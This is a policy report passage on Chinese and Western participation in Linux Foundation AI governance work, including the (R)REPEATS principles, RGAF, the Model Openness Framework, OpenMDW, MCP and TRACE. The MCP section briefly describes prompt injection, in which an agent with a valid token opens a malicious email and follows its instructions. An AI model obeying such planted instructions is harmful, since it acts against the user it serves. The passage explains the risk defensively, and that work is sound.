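Most of Tencent's themes are in the final text, but this is weak evidence of its influence because most were also in everyone else's principles. For example, Tencent called for explainable models and explanations of decisions in its slides, but the group added explainability as a principle ten weeks later and credited AT&T in its minutes.

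The wording is better evidence, and much of it comes from the Pentagon. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US military, had recommended five AI principles in October 2019. The foundation's group listed them among its references, along with guidelines from the European Union, the OECD and two professional associations. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) gives the advisers' text, and three of the foundation's definitions follow it closely:

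- Equitability repeats the call for "deliberate steps" to avoid bias that would "inadvertently cause harm".
- Explainability repeats the hope that engineering will be "sufficiently advanced such that technical experts possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology.
- Security repeats the demand that developers test a system over its entire life cycle, within an explicit and well-defined domain of use.

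No sentence in the final text follows Tencent's wording as closely. Still, a Tencent employee put their name to principles that borrowed from American military advisers, and the minutes record no objection. This is evidence for the hopeful view of these foundations. Engineers and policy staff can evidently share technical language across a political divide, at least when it is general enough to suit any careful developer.

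The most important omission is human control. The Pentagon's advisers wanted AI systems to be "governable", meaning that people or automatic mechanisms could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. Tencent wanted "effective control by humans" and precautions to ensure that any future AGI or ASI (AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of work) would serve humanity.

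Saucedo's draft included "governable" too, though the slides don't define the term and it may have had a narrower meaning, such as the ability to withdraw a faulty model. After Tencent's presentation, the group marked "private", "secure" and "govern" for review. Privacy and security became principles in the final text but governability did not, and the minutes record no reason.

The slides for the board, LF AI & Data's *Linux Foundation AI Principles* (2020), still mention human control in passing in their notes on reproducibility and accountability, but the definitions don't require it. This was a missed opportunity, because the American advisers and Tencent had both asked for it. A requirement that every deployed system have a tested way to switch it off would have been easier to check than most of what the group adopted.

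The copy of Tencent's text on the Tencent Research Institute's website calls for "digital security, physical security, and political security", while the April slides have "social" in place of "political". The website copy has no date, so it's unclear whether Tencent softened the phrase for the April audience or had already changed it.

### What the eight principles ask for

The name (R)REPEATS comes from the initials of the eight principles. The table gives a short definition of each principle and a judgement of whether an outsider could check it.

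| Principle | What it asks | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | An independent team using the same methods, data and software reaches the same conclusions | Yes, if the developer releases everything needed |
| Robustness | The system stays stable and performs well as conditions change, and people keep assessing its risks | Partly. It needs a named test and a passing score |
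| Equitability | Developers take deliberate steps to avoid harmful bias | Partly. It needs a chosen measure of bias |
| Privacy | The system protects data about people throughout its life, including data it infers | Mostly no. Much of this happens inside the company |
| Explainability | People with different levels of expertise can get an explanation of how the system works and why it made a decision | Partly. Anyone can see whether an explanation exists, but it's harder to tell whether it is true |
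| Accountability | The AI and the people behind it explain, justify and take responsibility for its decisions | Mostly no. It doesn't say who must answer to whom |
| Transparency | Users know when they are dealing with an AI, and developers disclose its purpose, limits and expected accuracy | Yes, for most of it |
| Security | Developers test safety and security throughout the system's life, within a defined area of use | Partly. It needs published tests |

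Transparency comes closest to a working rule, because an outsider could check whether a model's documentation states its intended purpose and expected accuracy. But developers need to describe their training and test data only "where feasible".

Reproducibility is nearly as good but is described inconsistently. The board slides first require the same conclusions and "not necessarily the same results", but then state that any team using the same tools should get the same results. Two training runs of the same model often give slightly different scores, so without an agreed margin, one reviewer could pass a project that another could fail.

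The vagueness was partly deliberate. The board slides say that people can apply the principles across regions, cultures and moral values. According to Malaika, Ouali said at a webinar in April 2021 that the group had worded them carefully to suit varied international settings. The vague wording probably made it easier for Orange, IBM and Tencent to agree. It also left each project to make the hard choices, such as what to test and what counts as passing.

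The April webinar applied the principles to two examples. The first was a system that Orange and the University of Waterloo had built to classify encrypted internet traffic without reading its contents. Its developers removed internet addresses and other identifying details from the data, and said this served both privacy and equitability. In the second, Ludan Stoecklé of the bank BNP Paribas showed how RosaeNLG, a project hosted by the foundation, could write a plain explanation of why a bank had rejected a credit application.

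Both are sensible engineering, but there is no sign that either team changed anything because of (R)REPEATS. The webinar showed that existing work fitted the principles, which are broad and therefore easy to fit. In June the group was still calling for volunteers to test the principles, according to slides from LF AI & Data (2021).

### IBM's toolkits and who wrote them

The committee's software came from IBM. AI Fairness 360 measures bias in data and models and offers ways to reduce it. AI Explainability 360 helps people understand a model's decisions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox tests how easily someone can fool a model. For instance, it can make changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see, then check whether the model still recognises what is in it.

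These tools could have supplied some of the tests that the principles lacked, as a simple fairness calculation shows. Suppose a bank's model decides on 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. It approves 60 people in group A and 42 in group B. One standard measure, the disparate impact ratio, divides the second approval rate by the first:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under a common rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The model would have to approve six more people in group B to reach 0.80.

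Suppose that 70 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay their loans. The model approves 56 of the 70 and 40 of the 50, or 80% in each case. (Its other approvals, four in group A and two in group B, go to people who would default.) Equal opportunity, another standard fairness measure, compares only the approval rates among people who would repay. That gap is zero here, so the same 200 decisions pass this test even though they fail the other one.

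AI Fairness 360 can calculate both figures, but someone has to choose which one to use. The equitability principle requires only deliberate steps against bias, so a developer could publish whichever figure looked better. A usable norm would specify the measure, the groups and the threshold.

The toolkit can also adjust the data before anyone trains a new model. One method, called reweighing, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. The example has 102 approvals, so each group would have 51 in that case. Each approved person in group B gets a weight of 51 ÷ 42, or about 1.21, and each one in group A gets 51 ÷ 60, or 0.85. After the same adjustment for refusals, the two groups have equal approval rates in the weighted data.

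IBM staff were the toolkits' main public representatives. An early LF AI & Data project list links to all three toolkits on IBM's GitHub account. Samuel Hoffman of IBM Research demonstrated AI Fairness 360 to the committee, and Beat Buesser of IBM led the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

According to Jim Spohrer's notes of a January 2020 meeting, published by LF AI & Data, Singh said IBM would contribute the toolkits to the foundation if its community wanted and adopted them. Spohrer, who also worked for IBM, added that IBM's product team wanted to see other people use the code and contribute to it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had reached the foundation's senior project stage by October 2022, and by 2023 AI Explainability 360 was on a shared "Trusted-AI" account.

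The committee's records don't break the code down by author, so the share from outside IBM is unknown. People at other companies did build on the code. Xing Han of the data-visualisation company Plotly showed a heart-disease example that used AI Explainability 360, and in 2023 Suparna Bhattacharya of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) worked on linking the same toolkit to software that tracks where data and models come from. The minutes do not mention a code contribution to any of the three toolkits from Tencent or another Chinese company, though the planned link with Angel came closest.

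### Who came to the meetings

The public records contain nine usable attendance lists, five from the full committee and four from the principles group. Counting each person once per meeting gives 64 attendances.

| Employer | Full committee | Principles group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Orange | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Institute for Ethical AI (Saucedo) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Amdocs (Hermoni, including one meeting after leaving) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
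| AT&T (Roy, including after leaving) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tencent | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tech Mahindra | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ericsson | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Others, or employer not stated | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 21 | 64 |

IBM accounts for 31% of the attendances and Tencent for 6%. Tencent's attendees were Cao and Xiao, who each attended twice between September 2019 and April 2020. None of the four later lists includes an employee of a Chinese company. The table leaves out another list, from October 2022, because it mixes people who were on the call with people who were only invited. That list has 12 names, seven from IBM and none from a Chinese company.

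These numbers are rough. The full committee's log has about 30 entries, and most don't name who attended. It has no entries between November 2020 and October 2022. The principles group moved much of its discussion to the chat service Slack, where Cao may have contributed without joining a call. The attendance lists can also be incomplete. The notes for February 2023 include a comment from Bhattacharya, whose name is missing from that day's list.

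Meeting times probably kept some Chinese participants away, so absence from a late-night meeting is not good evidence of a political decision. Nat Subramanian of Tech Mahindra pointed out in September 2019 that people in China had the most trouble joining. The committee usually met at 10 a.m. in New York, which is 10 p.m. in Shenzhen for much of the year. In early 2021 the principles group met at 9 or 10 a.m. New York time to help participants in Asia, according to LF AI & Data, but that was still 10 or 11 p.m. in China. Later that year the group usually met at 11:30 a.m., close to midnight for Cao.

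Cao was still a chair in July 2020, when slides from LF AI & Data (2020) listed the same three leaders as at the start. Cao was also still on the principles group's membership list in late 2021. In October 2022, Malaika called a meeting to decide what the committee should do after a change in leadership. By the time the committee closed, its chair for Asia was Bhattacharya of HPE, an American company. Malaika was the chair for America, and Andreas Fehlner and Adrian Gonzalez Sanchez were the chairs for Europe.

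The reason for Cao's departure as chair and its exact date are unclear. But the regional system did not protect Chinese participation, because it balanced the regions the chairs represented regardless of their employers' home countries. An American company could therefore fill the Asian position.

### The badge

There is no evidence that the committee ever built its badge. The idea was there from the beginning, and in September 2019 Singh outlined three steps: tracking where data and models came from, then certification, then badges. Singh also pointed the committee to IBM's proposal for "factsheets", documents in which the supplier of an AI service would declare how it built and tested the service.

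The badge then became a lower priority. The December 2020 slides for the board listed publishing the principles as a short-term task, trying them on a real project as a medium-term one, and badges and auditing methods among the long-term ideas to "explore". An appendix appears to suggest making the principles mandatory, or at least a standard for trusted AI, but the sentence is garbled and the slides don't develop the idea.

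In May 2023, more than three years after the launch, a meeting agenda included the question of whether members wanted "to go ahead with badges". The log doesn't record an answer. When the committee closed, its web page, LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI*, still described a badge or certification process as a future direction. The committee's records contain no set of criteria, applicants or certified projects.

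The foundation's board had the formal power to run such a scheme, but assessing projects takes money and staff time, and somebody has to tell a popular project that it has failed. A volunteer committee that met once or twice a month had little capacity for that. Starting with Saucedo's list of bad practices would have taken less money and staff time, because projects could have filled it in themselves and published the answers.

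### The 2024 merger and the four tests

In early 2024 the committee became the Responsible AI Workstream of the Generative AI Commons, at the Commons' request. LF AI & Data presented this as a move towards frameworks and draft standards. The change also widened the committee's subject to include AI safety and legislation. According to LF AI & Data, existing activities continued, and the workstream spent most of 2024 on a new framework.

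The committee's work does poorly as a shared safety norm, even allowing for the gaps in its records. It partly passes the first test, which is whether the wording is specific. Most of the Transparency principle and much of the Reproducibility principle are clear enough to apply, but the other principles are too vague.

It narrowly passes the second test, participation from both countries. Tencent supplied a chair, a presentation and a named author, and the council that approved the text included representatives of five Chinese companies. But Tencent did most of the visible Chinese work, and two people account for all of Tencent's recorded attendances.

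(R)REPEATS fails the third test. An outsider could check parts of it if a developer published enough information, but no project had to publish anything, and the badge that might have changed this never appeared. On present evidence it also fails the fourth, since no company or project is on record as changing its conduct because of the principles. Someone may have done so without announcing it, but the group was asking for volunteers and feedback and had good reason to publicise a success.

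That makes (R)REPEATS a fairly weak joint document. The text outlasted its original chairs and was still on the foundation's website when the committee closed. The cooperation behind it did not last as long, and there is no record of Tencent taking an active part after the principles came out in February 2021.

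## Responsible-AI frameworks, model licences and agent security work since 2024

In March 2025, LF AI & Data published a framework that restored human control, which the Trusted AI Committee's principles lacked. The framework came from the Generative AI Commons, which had absorbed the committee a year earlier. The Commons had also produced a system for grading how open an AI model is, and the Linux Foundation followed with a standard licence for models. These texts are more specific than the committee's principles. ByteDance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) have both used the licence, which contains no safety requirements. Their use of it is the clearest case of Chinese developers adopting a text from these foundations.

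### The Responsible Generative AI Framework

The Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) is guidance for people who build or choose generative AI systems. Drafting took most of 2024. According to LF AI & Data's *Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) Version 0.9* (2025), the Commons reviewed the text on 22 January 2025 and the Technical Advisory Council approved its publication on 30 January. Huawei and ZTE had votes on the council, so they could have objected.

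*責任ある生成AIフレームワーク（RGAF）* (Demirkan, Zaalouk and colleagues, 2025), the Japanese edition of the framework, defines nine "dimensions" and lists difficulties and some possible remedies for each. The table includes one or two remedies for each dimension.

| Dimension | Examples of what it recommends |
|---|---|
| Human-centred and aligned | Involve a wide range of people in the design |
| Accessible and inclusive | Use open-source tools and subsidies to lower costs |
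| Robust, reliable and safe | Filter harmful output and keep monitoring the system |
| Transparent and explainable | Release the model with detailed documentation |
| Accountable and rectifiable | Put someone in charge and keep records for auditors |
| Private and secure | Encrypt data and limit what the system can reach |
| Compliant and controllable | Build in controls and audit compliance regularly |
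| Ethical and fair | Audit the system for bias |
| Environmentally sustainable | Publish the environmental cost of training and running the system |

The seventh dimension, controllability, fills the main gap in the older principles. The framework defines it as the ability to manage a system, keep it working as intended, and correct it or shut it down when necessary, but doesn't require developers to test the shutdown mechanism or publish the results.

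The definition of safety is much stricter, and probably no large language model could meet it today. It requires that a developer be able to prove the system is safe, rather than assume so from experiments or arguments. But the remedies are everyday measures, such as filtering output, checking facts and using existing benchmarks to rank a model's risks, and a company could adopt all of them without coming close to a proof.

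Demirkan and colleagues leave scoring for later, but they suggest rating each part of a system on every dimension and taking an average, perhaps a weighted one. An average is a poor measure of safety. A system that scores 90% on eight dimensions and zero on controllability averages 80%, even though nobody can switch it off. Requiring a minimum score on each dimension would avoid this.

### Its treatment of China, and who wrote it

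Demirkan and colleagues compare the framework's nine dimensions with the EU's AI Act, an American risk-management framework, Singapore's AI strategy and China's AI plans. For China, they list the cybersecurity and personal-information laws under privacy, and guidance against discrimination in facial recognition under fairness. They note that the Chinese government supports human-centred AI but has no clear guidelines on it.

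This could help Chinese and Western companies discuss their obligations under the same headings, but those headings can hide large differences. For example, China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values", which the comparison doesn't mention. A Chinese company could reasonably list that rule under compliance, next to a European company's data-protection duties.

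By April 2026, LF AI & Data was describing the framework with references to the EU and American texts and to documents from the OECD, UNESCO and the standards body ISO. It no longer listed China's plans, but it had also dropped Singapore's strategy, so this is weak evidence of a political choice.

LF AI & Data presented the framework to nearly 200 people in New York in March 2025 and later answered some of their questions in writing. When asked about the political climate, it replied that the work was a global community effort to provide helpful guidelines. It had no plan to turn the framework into regulation, which may keep the work out of political trouble but also means that nobody has to comply.

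The framework lists four authors without their employers: Haluk Demirkan, Adel Zaalouk, Suparna Bhattacharya and Susan Malaika. LF AI & Data's list of the old committee's chairs shows Bhattacharya at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Malaika at IBM. The authors also thank 20 people for feedback, support and contributions, including Anni Lai of Futurewei and Vini Jaiswal, who worked for TikTok when drafting began in February 2024. No contributor from Huawei itself is identified, though most of the 20 people are listed without an employer.

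The workstream's public minutes stop in September 2023, so it is unclear what Lai or Jaiswal contributed. Their names appear in a list of 20, which is much weaker evidence of a contribution than a draft or a recorded comment would be. Tencent's part in the older principles is better documented.

In April 2026, LF AI & Data added a list of 32 free tools, sorted by dimension. It includes IBM's three toolkits and Inspect AI, the British government's software for testing models. It also includes Beaver, which appears to be Peking University's tool for training safer language models. These tools could supply tests that the framework lacks, but LF AI & Data neither requires nor endorses any of them.

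A companion article, LF AI & Data's *Part 2* (2026), matches one of the tools, TrustyAI, to the framework. Like the committee's 2021 webinar, the article places existing work under broad headings. It does not show that anyone changed a system because of those headings.

### The Model Openness Framework

Many companies call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights, the numbers it learns in training, sometimes under a restrictive licence. *The Model Openness Framework* (MOF; White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check such claims. It lists 17 components of a complete release and sorts releases into three classes, with Class I the most complete.

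| Class | Components it requires | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, change and share the model |
| II: Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, and supporting software | Repeat the developer's tests and study its training method |
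| I: Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, training data, the code that prepared the data, and saved copies of the model from during training | Try to reproduce the model |

A model card describes a model's uses, performance and risks, and a data card describes the data behind it. The last two of the 17 components, sample outputs and metadata, are optional.

A model gets a class only if every required component is available under an acceptable open licence, except training data, which can have any licence or none. A developer can withhold its training code and still reach Class III, but a model with restrictions on its weights gets no class.

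The developer grades its own model by listing what it has released, checking the licences and claiming a class, and a website, the Model Openness Tool, gives it a badge. White and colleagues' system relies on developers to be honest and on other people to file disputes, but an outsider can check most of a claim fairly quickly by seeing whether the files are there.

The Commons has created a badge with public criteria, which the Trusted AI Committee never did. The framework has also reached governments through the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a guide for policymakers that includes a table of the framework's components. It works better as a written, checkable practice than the old principles or the RGAF.

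Chinese participation is harder to find. Two of the seven authors worked for the Linux Foundation, one for IBM, one for the University of Oxford and one for Columbia University. The other two gave the Commons as their affiliation. Arnaud Le Hors, one of the Commons' two co-chairs, is an author, but the other co-chair, Lai, is not.

### One licence for everything in a model

Under the MOF, a careful developer might need a software licence for the code, a data licence for the weights and a third licence for the documents. Mike Dolan, a lawyer and senior vice-president at the Linux Foundation, writes in *For Approval* (2026) that academic researchers found this confusing and wanted one licence for the whole release. The foundation published such a licence, OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), in 2025.

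The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) credits Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and "others" with helping to develop the licence. The PyTorch Foundation was also involved. Huawei had a seat on its board at the time, but it is unclear whether Huawei took part in the drafting.

The short licence lets anyone use, change, sell or share the model and whatever comes with it, as long as they pass on the licence and any copyright notices. It gives the developer no control over what people do with the model's output.

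Under the first version, users lost these rights if they sued over a patent. Version 1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released in May 2026, extends the rule to copyright. If a newspaper used a model under version 1.1 and then sued the developer, claiming that the model infringes the copyright in its articles, the newspaper would lose its right to use the model unless the developer had sued first.

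In August 2026, Dolan asked the Open Source Initiative, which decides whether licences count as open source, to approve version 1.1. Dolan acknowledged that much of the debate was about the copyright rule. Reviewers were still arguing when Dolan replied on 29 August, and the initiative does not appear to have announced a decision since.

Nvidia is the largest known adopter, with 19 models under version 1.1 by August 2026. Dolan's list of other users includes the American companies Arcee AI and Poolside, and two Chinese organisations, ByteDance and BAAI. ByteDance used version 1.0 for its Seed-X models, and BAAI used it for OpenSeek Small.

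This is useful evidence that Chinese developers will adopt a text that American companies helped to write, since they had plenty of alternatives and didn't need permission to choose one. ByteDance isn't a known member of the PyTorch Foundation, so a company can evidently adopt a foundation's text without paying for membership.

OpenMDW has almost nothing to do with safety. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that the licence sets the rights that come with whatever a publisher shares, but does not require the publisher to share anything in particular. A company could release a model with no safety tests, no description of its data and a known tendency to give dangerous advice, and still comply with every term.

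### Grading a Chinese model

In July 2025 ByteDance released Seed-X, a family of translation models with seven billion parameters. Seed-X is much smaller and more specialised than the leading Chinese models, but it is a good example to grade because ByteDance released it under the Linux Foundation's own licence.

Class I, the highest class, requires the training data, which ByteDance has not published. Class II requires the full training code, which ByteDance does not appear to have released either. That leaves Class III, which has six components.

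| Component | What ByteDance released | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Part of the release under OpenMDW-1.0 | Probably, but the licence is a problem on a strict reading |
| Final weights | Available under OpenMDW-1.0 | Yes |
| Technical report | A separate paper | Yes, if the paper has an open licence |
| Evaluation results | Translation scores in the paper | Yes, on the same condition |
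| Model card | A page alongside the weights | Yes |
| Data card | Apparently no separate card, but the paper describes the data | Depends on the reviewer |

Seed-X could qualify for Class III or for no class, depending on how strictly a reviewer applies the criteria. White and colleagues let developers combine some documents, so a full description of the data in the technical paper might count as a data card, but they don't specify how much detail it needs.

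The 2024 text of the MOF requires the architecture to have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which had not approved OpenMDW, the licence Seed-X uses, by the end of August 2026. Under a literal reading, Seed-X would therefore fail this requirement. The Linux Foundation surely doesn't want its own licence to fail its own framework, and it may have changed the rule since 2024.

Low grades are normal for American and European models too. A May 2026 survey by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, described by TechTarget, covered 68 models from all kinds of developers. Using a different scale, O'Grady found that none of the 40 models that weren't closed qualified as open-source AI. Half of those 40 had open weights, and the other half had weights available only under more restrictive terms.

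Leading Chinese developers have mostly used other licences. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 that April under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences with few conditions, and the MOF accepts them for weights. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* argues that the legal status of open models like R1 is still hard to characterise because software licences may not suit AI models. Developers already using a familiar licence may not see this as a pressing reason to change.

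Some Chinese licences would keep a model out of every class. Moonshot AI licensed Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Huawei's 2025 licence for its openPangu models barred their use in the European Union. Huawei had long had a seat on LF AI & Data's board by then, so a seat clearly doesn't commit a company to the foundation's idea of openness.

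### Openness and safety

Some of the MOF's requirements help outsiders find risks, while others only let people use the model. The table separates them.

| Requirement | What it can reveal about risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | How the model performed on particular tests | The developer chooses the tests |
| Model card | Intended uses, known risks and precautions | The framework recommends this content but doesn't require it |
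| Data card | Where the data came from and how it might be biased | The content is again only a recommendation |
| Evaluation code and data | Whether the published results are correct | They cover only the tests that the developer ran |
| Training data | Private, biased or dangerous material | Developers rarely publish it |
| Weights, architecture and code for running the model | Nothing directly, but outsiders can run their own tests | People can also remove the model's safeguards |
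| Open licence | Nothing | It grants rights of use |

The first row matters most for a safety norm. A developer has to publish test results, but none of the tests has to be about safety. A translation model can meet the requirement with translation scores alone, and a chatbot with mathematics scores. White and colleagues explicitly leave AI safety outside the framework's scope, along with security, privacy and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

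Open weights help safety because researchers can test a model without the developer's permission. A company in California can examine a model from Hangzhou, and vice versa, even if the two firms have no contact. But a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, or see what they do with it.

Under the framework, a safety measure can count against a model. BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM language model under a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses. White and colleagues therefore don't classify BLOOM as open, though they do classify GPT-J, an older model without such restrictions, that way. Such terms are hard to enforce, so removing them may not do much harm, but developers who want the badge have a reason to leave them out.

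Demirkan and colleagues acknowledge that an open model isn't necessarily trustworthy. They recommend adding DecodingTrust, a set of tests for problems such as toxic output, privacy leaks and vulnerability to manipulated inputs. They also try to link every component of the MOF to a dimension of responsible AI, but some of the links are weak. For example, they link the file that lists a model's components and licences to controllability, though such a file would not help anyone stop the model.

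A better approach would be to add a few named safety tests to Class III. The MOF already has public criteria, a website and a badge, so the Commons could do this with little extra administration. It would probably be harder to get American and Chinese developers to agree on the tests and to accept that a popular model might lose its badge.

### Access rules for AI agents

AI agents need further rules because they act on other systems. The AAIF's Model Context Protocol (MCP) has detailed rules on who may use what. The November 2025 version builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft internet standard that lets a program act for someone without knowing that person's password. Suppose that an agent needs to read a user's calendar over the internet:

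1. The agent's software contacts the calendar server, which refuses the request and directs it to a service that grants permission.
2. The user logs in to that service and approves the access.
3. The service issues a token, a temporary digital pass that is valid only for the calendar server.
4. The calendar server checks the token and lets the agent in. It must reject tokens meant for other servers, and it must not pass this one on to another service.

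Without the last step, a malicious or badly designed server could use the token elsewhere. A tester can easily check this step by sending the server a token meant for another service and seeing whether the server rejects it. Most of the RGAF's recommendations are much harder to test.

But authorisation is an optional part of MCP, and it can't prevent every attack. An agent with a valid token for reading a user's email might open a malicious message and follow the instructions in it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Under MCP's specification, developers are also supposed to obtain the user's consent before an agent runs a tool, but the protocol can't enforce this.

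Huawei, Lenovo and Alibaba joined the AAIF in 2026, after MCP's maintainers had written these rules. As Gold members, the three companies can take part in the working group on security and privacy, but it is unclear whether any of them has, or whether anyone from a Chinese company helped write the rules.

There is better evidence that Chinese companies use MCP. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all began supporting it in 2025. If their servers also follow its authorisation rules, Chinese and American companies would share a security practice more concrete than anything LF AI & Data has produced. The wrong-token test would be an easy way to check whether they do.

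### TRACE and the problem of trusting the chip

TRACE is a specification for hardware-backed evidence of what software a remote computer actually ran, which access rules don't show. Such evidence usually relies on attestation, in which a chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software running on it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected. If someone has changed the software even slightly, the two fingerprints won't match.

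This would make published safety tests more useful. A company might test a model with a safety filter and then quietly run it for customers without one. Attestation could reveal the difference if the fingerprint covers the filter as well as the model. But it would prove only that the expected software ran, not that the software was safe.

American and Chinese companies may find it hard to agree on whose chips to trust. The customer has to believe that the manufacturer designed the chip honestly and kept the key secret. An American bank might not accept a signature from a Huawei chip, and a Chinese bank might feel the same about Nvidia. A common format would let each side read the other's evidence but wouldn't give them a reason to believe it. It is unclear whether any Chinese company has helped to write TRACE or plans to support it.

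### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with many cloud providers, security companies, model developers and open-source organisations. Its members aim to share tools for protecting AI systems, including open-weight models and the software around agents. They also work on vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maintainers first so they can fix it before attackers find out.

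Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported on 2 September that Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation, which made its own announcement on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). The foundation had been a partner from the start, so the practical change may be modest. Vaughan-Nichols expected companies to contribute more readily once they no longer saw the alliance as Nvidia's. This should matter especially to Huawei and Cambricon, which make rival AI chips, but it is unclear whether either has joined.

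Chinese members could also face a legal difficulty, because China has since 2021 required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days of discovery. A Chinese company that received an early warning might therefore have to tell the ministry before a fix was ready, and American members might then hesitate to share the most serious flaws. The alliance is only a few months old and has had little time to agree on a way to handle this. One that worked could be a valuable security norm.

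### Which Chinese organisations took part

The table covers the texts with some public evidence of Chinese participation. It omits TRACE and the Open Secure AI Alliance because neither has a known Chinese author or member.

| Organisation | RGAF | MOF and OpenMDW | MCP through the AAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | No known contributor | No known author or adopter | Gold member |
| Futurewei | Anni Lai, named contributor | Lai co-chairs the group responsible for the MOF; no known author | None known |
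| ByteDance and TikTok | Vini Jaiswal, named contributor | OpenMDW for Seed-X | None known |
| BAAI | None known | OpenMDW for OpenSeek Small | None known |
| Alibaba | None known | None known | Gold member |
| Lenovo | None known | None known | Gold member |
| Tencent | None known | None known | Uses MCP; not known to be a member |
| Baidu | None known | None known | Uses MCP; not known to be a member |
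| ZTE, Ant Group, Cambricon | None known | None known | None known |

"None known" does not mean that anyone kept a company out. The RGAF lists most contributors without naming their employers, and a company can use a licence or follow a security rule without telling the Linux Foundation. Some companies may also have had little interest. Cambricon, for instance, makes chips and has no obvious need for a model licence.

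Tencent's absence is more notable because it helped to write the older principles, and two of its employees were still on the committee's participant list when the workstream took over. The RGAF thanks neither of them. But the Commons has open membership, so Tencent or any other Chinese developer could propose a safety test for Class III without paying for a board seat.

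## What code contributions reveal about cooperation and influence

Chinese companies have had more influence on the foundations' code than on their responsible-AI guidance. Their best-documented work is on PyTorch, where Huawei engineers helped build and document the standard way to run it on non-Nvidia chips. Engineers from Intel, Google and Amazon Web Services attended the same meetings. The work concerns compatibility, not safety, but it is good evidence that Chinese and Western companies can maintain a technical norm together.

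### Four projects given to LF AI & Data

Tencent, Baidu, ZTE and Zilliz each gave a project to the foundation now called LF AI & Data between 2018 and 2020. Companies that do this usually hope that outsiders will adopt the software and help maintain it. Only Zilliz's project, Milvus, seems to have achieved this to a useful extent.

| Project | Donor | What it does | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
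| Angel | Tencent, 2018 | Trains very large models across many machines | Reached the senior stage in December 2019; little visible development in recent years |
| EDL | Baidu, 2018 | Adds or removes machines while a model is training | Stayed at a junior stage; appears dormant |
| Adlik | ZTE, 2019 | Shrinks trained models and runs them on different chips | Several releases in its first few years; little visible development since |
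| Milvus | Zilliz, 2020 | Searches for items with similar meaning | Reached the senior stage in June 2021; very active |

Tencent developed Angel with Peking University for jobs such as choosing advertisements, where a model can be too large for one machine. Some machines store the model's parameters, while others process the data and send back updates. EDL, short for Elastic Deep Learning, can take processors from a running training job when a data centre is crowded. If one job is using 80 of a company's 100 processors and a second job needs 40, EDL can cut the first job to 60 so that both can run.

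EDL was built mainly around PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own AI framework, but most developers worldwide chose PyTorch. Angel and Adlik also competed with tools from much larger communities. Rivals had little reason to maintain any of the three, and when a project's donor lost interest, there were few other people to take over.

Milvus had a better chance of attracting outside contributors because companies could use it with any model. It stores texts or images as lists of numbers and quickly finds the lists closest to a query, which lets a chatbot look up relevant documents. Nvidia contributed code that runs these searches on its chips, which could help it sell more of them. But employees of Zilliz, the company that created Milvus, still appear to do most of the maintenance, so outside companies help with the project more than they share control of it.

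For comparison, the ONNX model format has 8,039 contributors from 998 organisations, according to *LF AI & Data*, a page on LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's tool for measuring activity. Microsoft and Facebook started ONNX together, and a format is only useful if competitors adopt it. None of the four Chinese projects had that advantage and, unlike IBM's trusted-AI toolkits, none tests models for safety.

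### How another company's chip plugs in to PyTorch

PyTorch users write the same instruction to multiply two tables of numbers whichever chip does the work. PyTorch then has to find the right code for the chip. PyTorch describes the method using Huawei's Ascend chips and Intel's Gaudi chips as examples:

1. The chip company publishes a plug-in with its own versions of PyTorch's operations. Huawei's plug-in is called torch_npu.
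2. When a program starts PyTorch, PyTorch looks for installed plug-ins and loads them.
3. The user puts some data on the chip. PyTorch attaches a "dispatch key" to the data, which identifies the kind of device.
4. The user asks for an operation, such as multiplication. PyTorch's dispatcher reads the key and sends the work to the plug-in's version of that operation.
5. If the plug-in has no such version, a fallback can do the work another way, for example on the computer's ordinary processor.

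PyTorch typically has room for no more than 64 keys. Nvidia's chips have their own, but PyTorch can't give one to every new chip company, so it reserves a key called PrivateUse1 for outside chips. This lets a company add its hardware without changing PyTorch's core code.

The PrivateUse1 key began as little more than a placeholder. Chips could use it for basic arithmetic, but it lacked good support for much of what serious training requires, such as splitting a job across many chips or saving progress. Making it fully usable took more than 100 sets of changes.

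Automatic loading, the second step in the list, is also fairly new. Users previously had to add a line to their programs to load torch_npu, or a different line for Gaudi, which was a large nuisance for a company with thousands of programs written for Nvidia.

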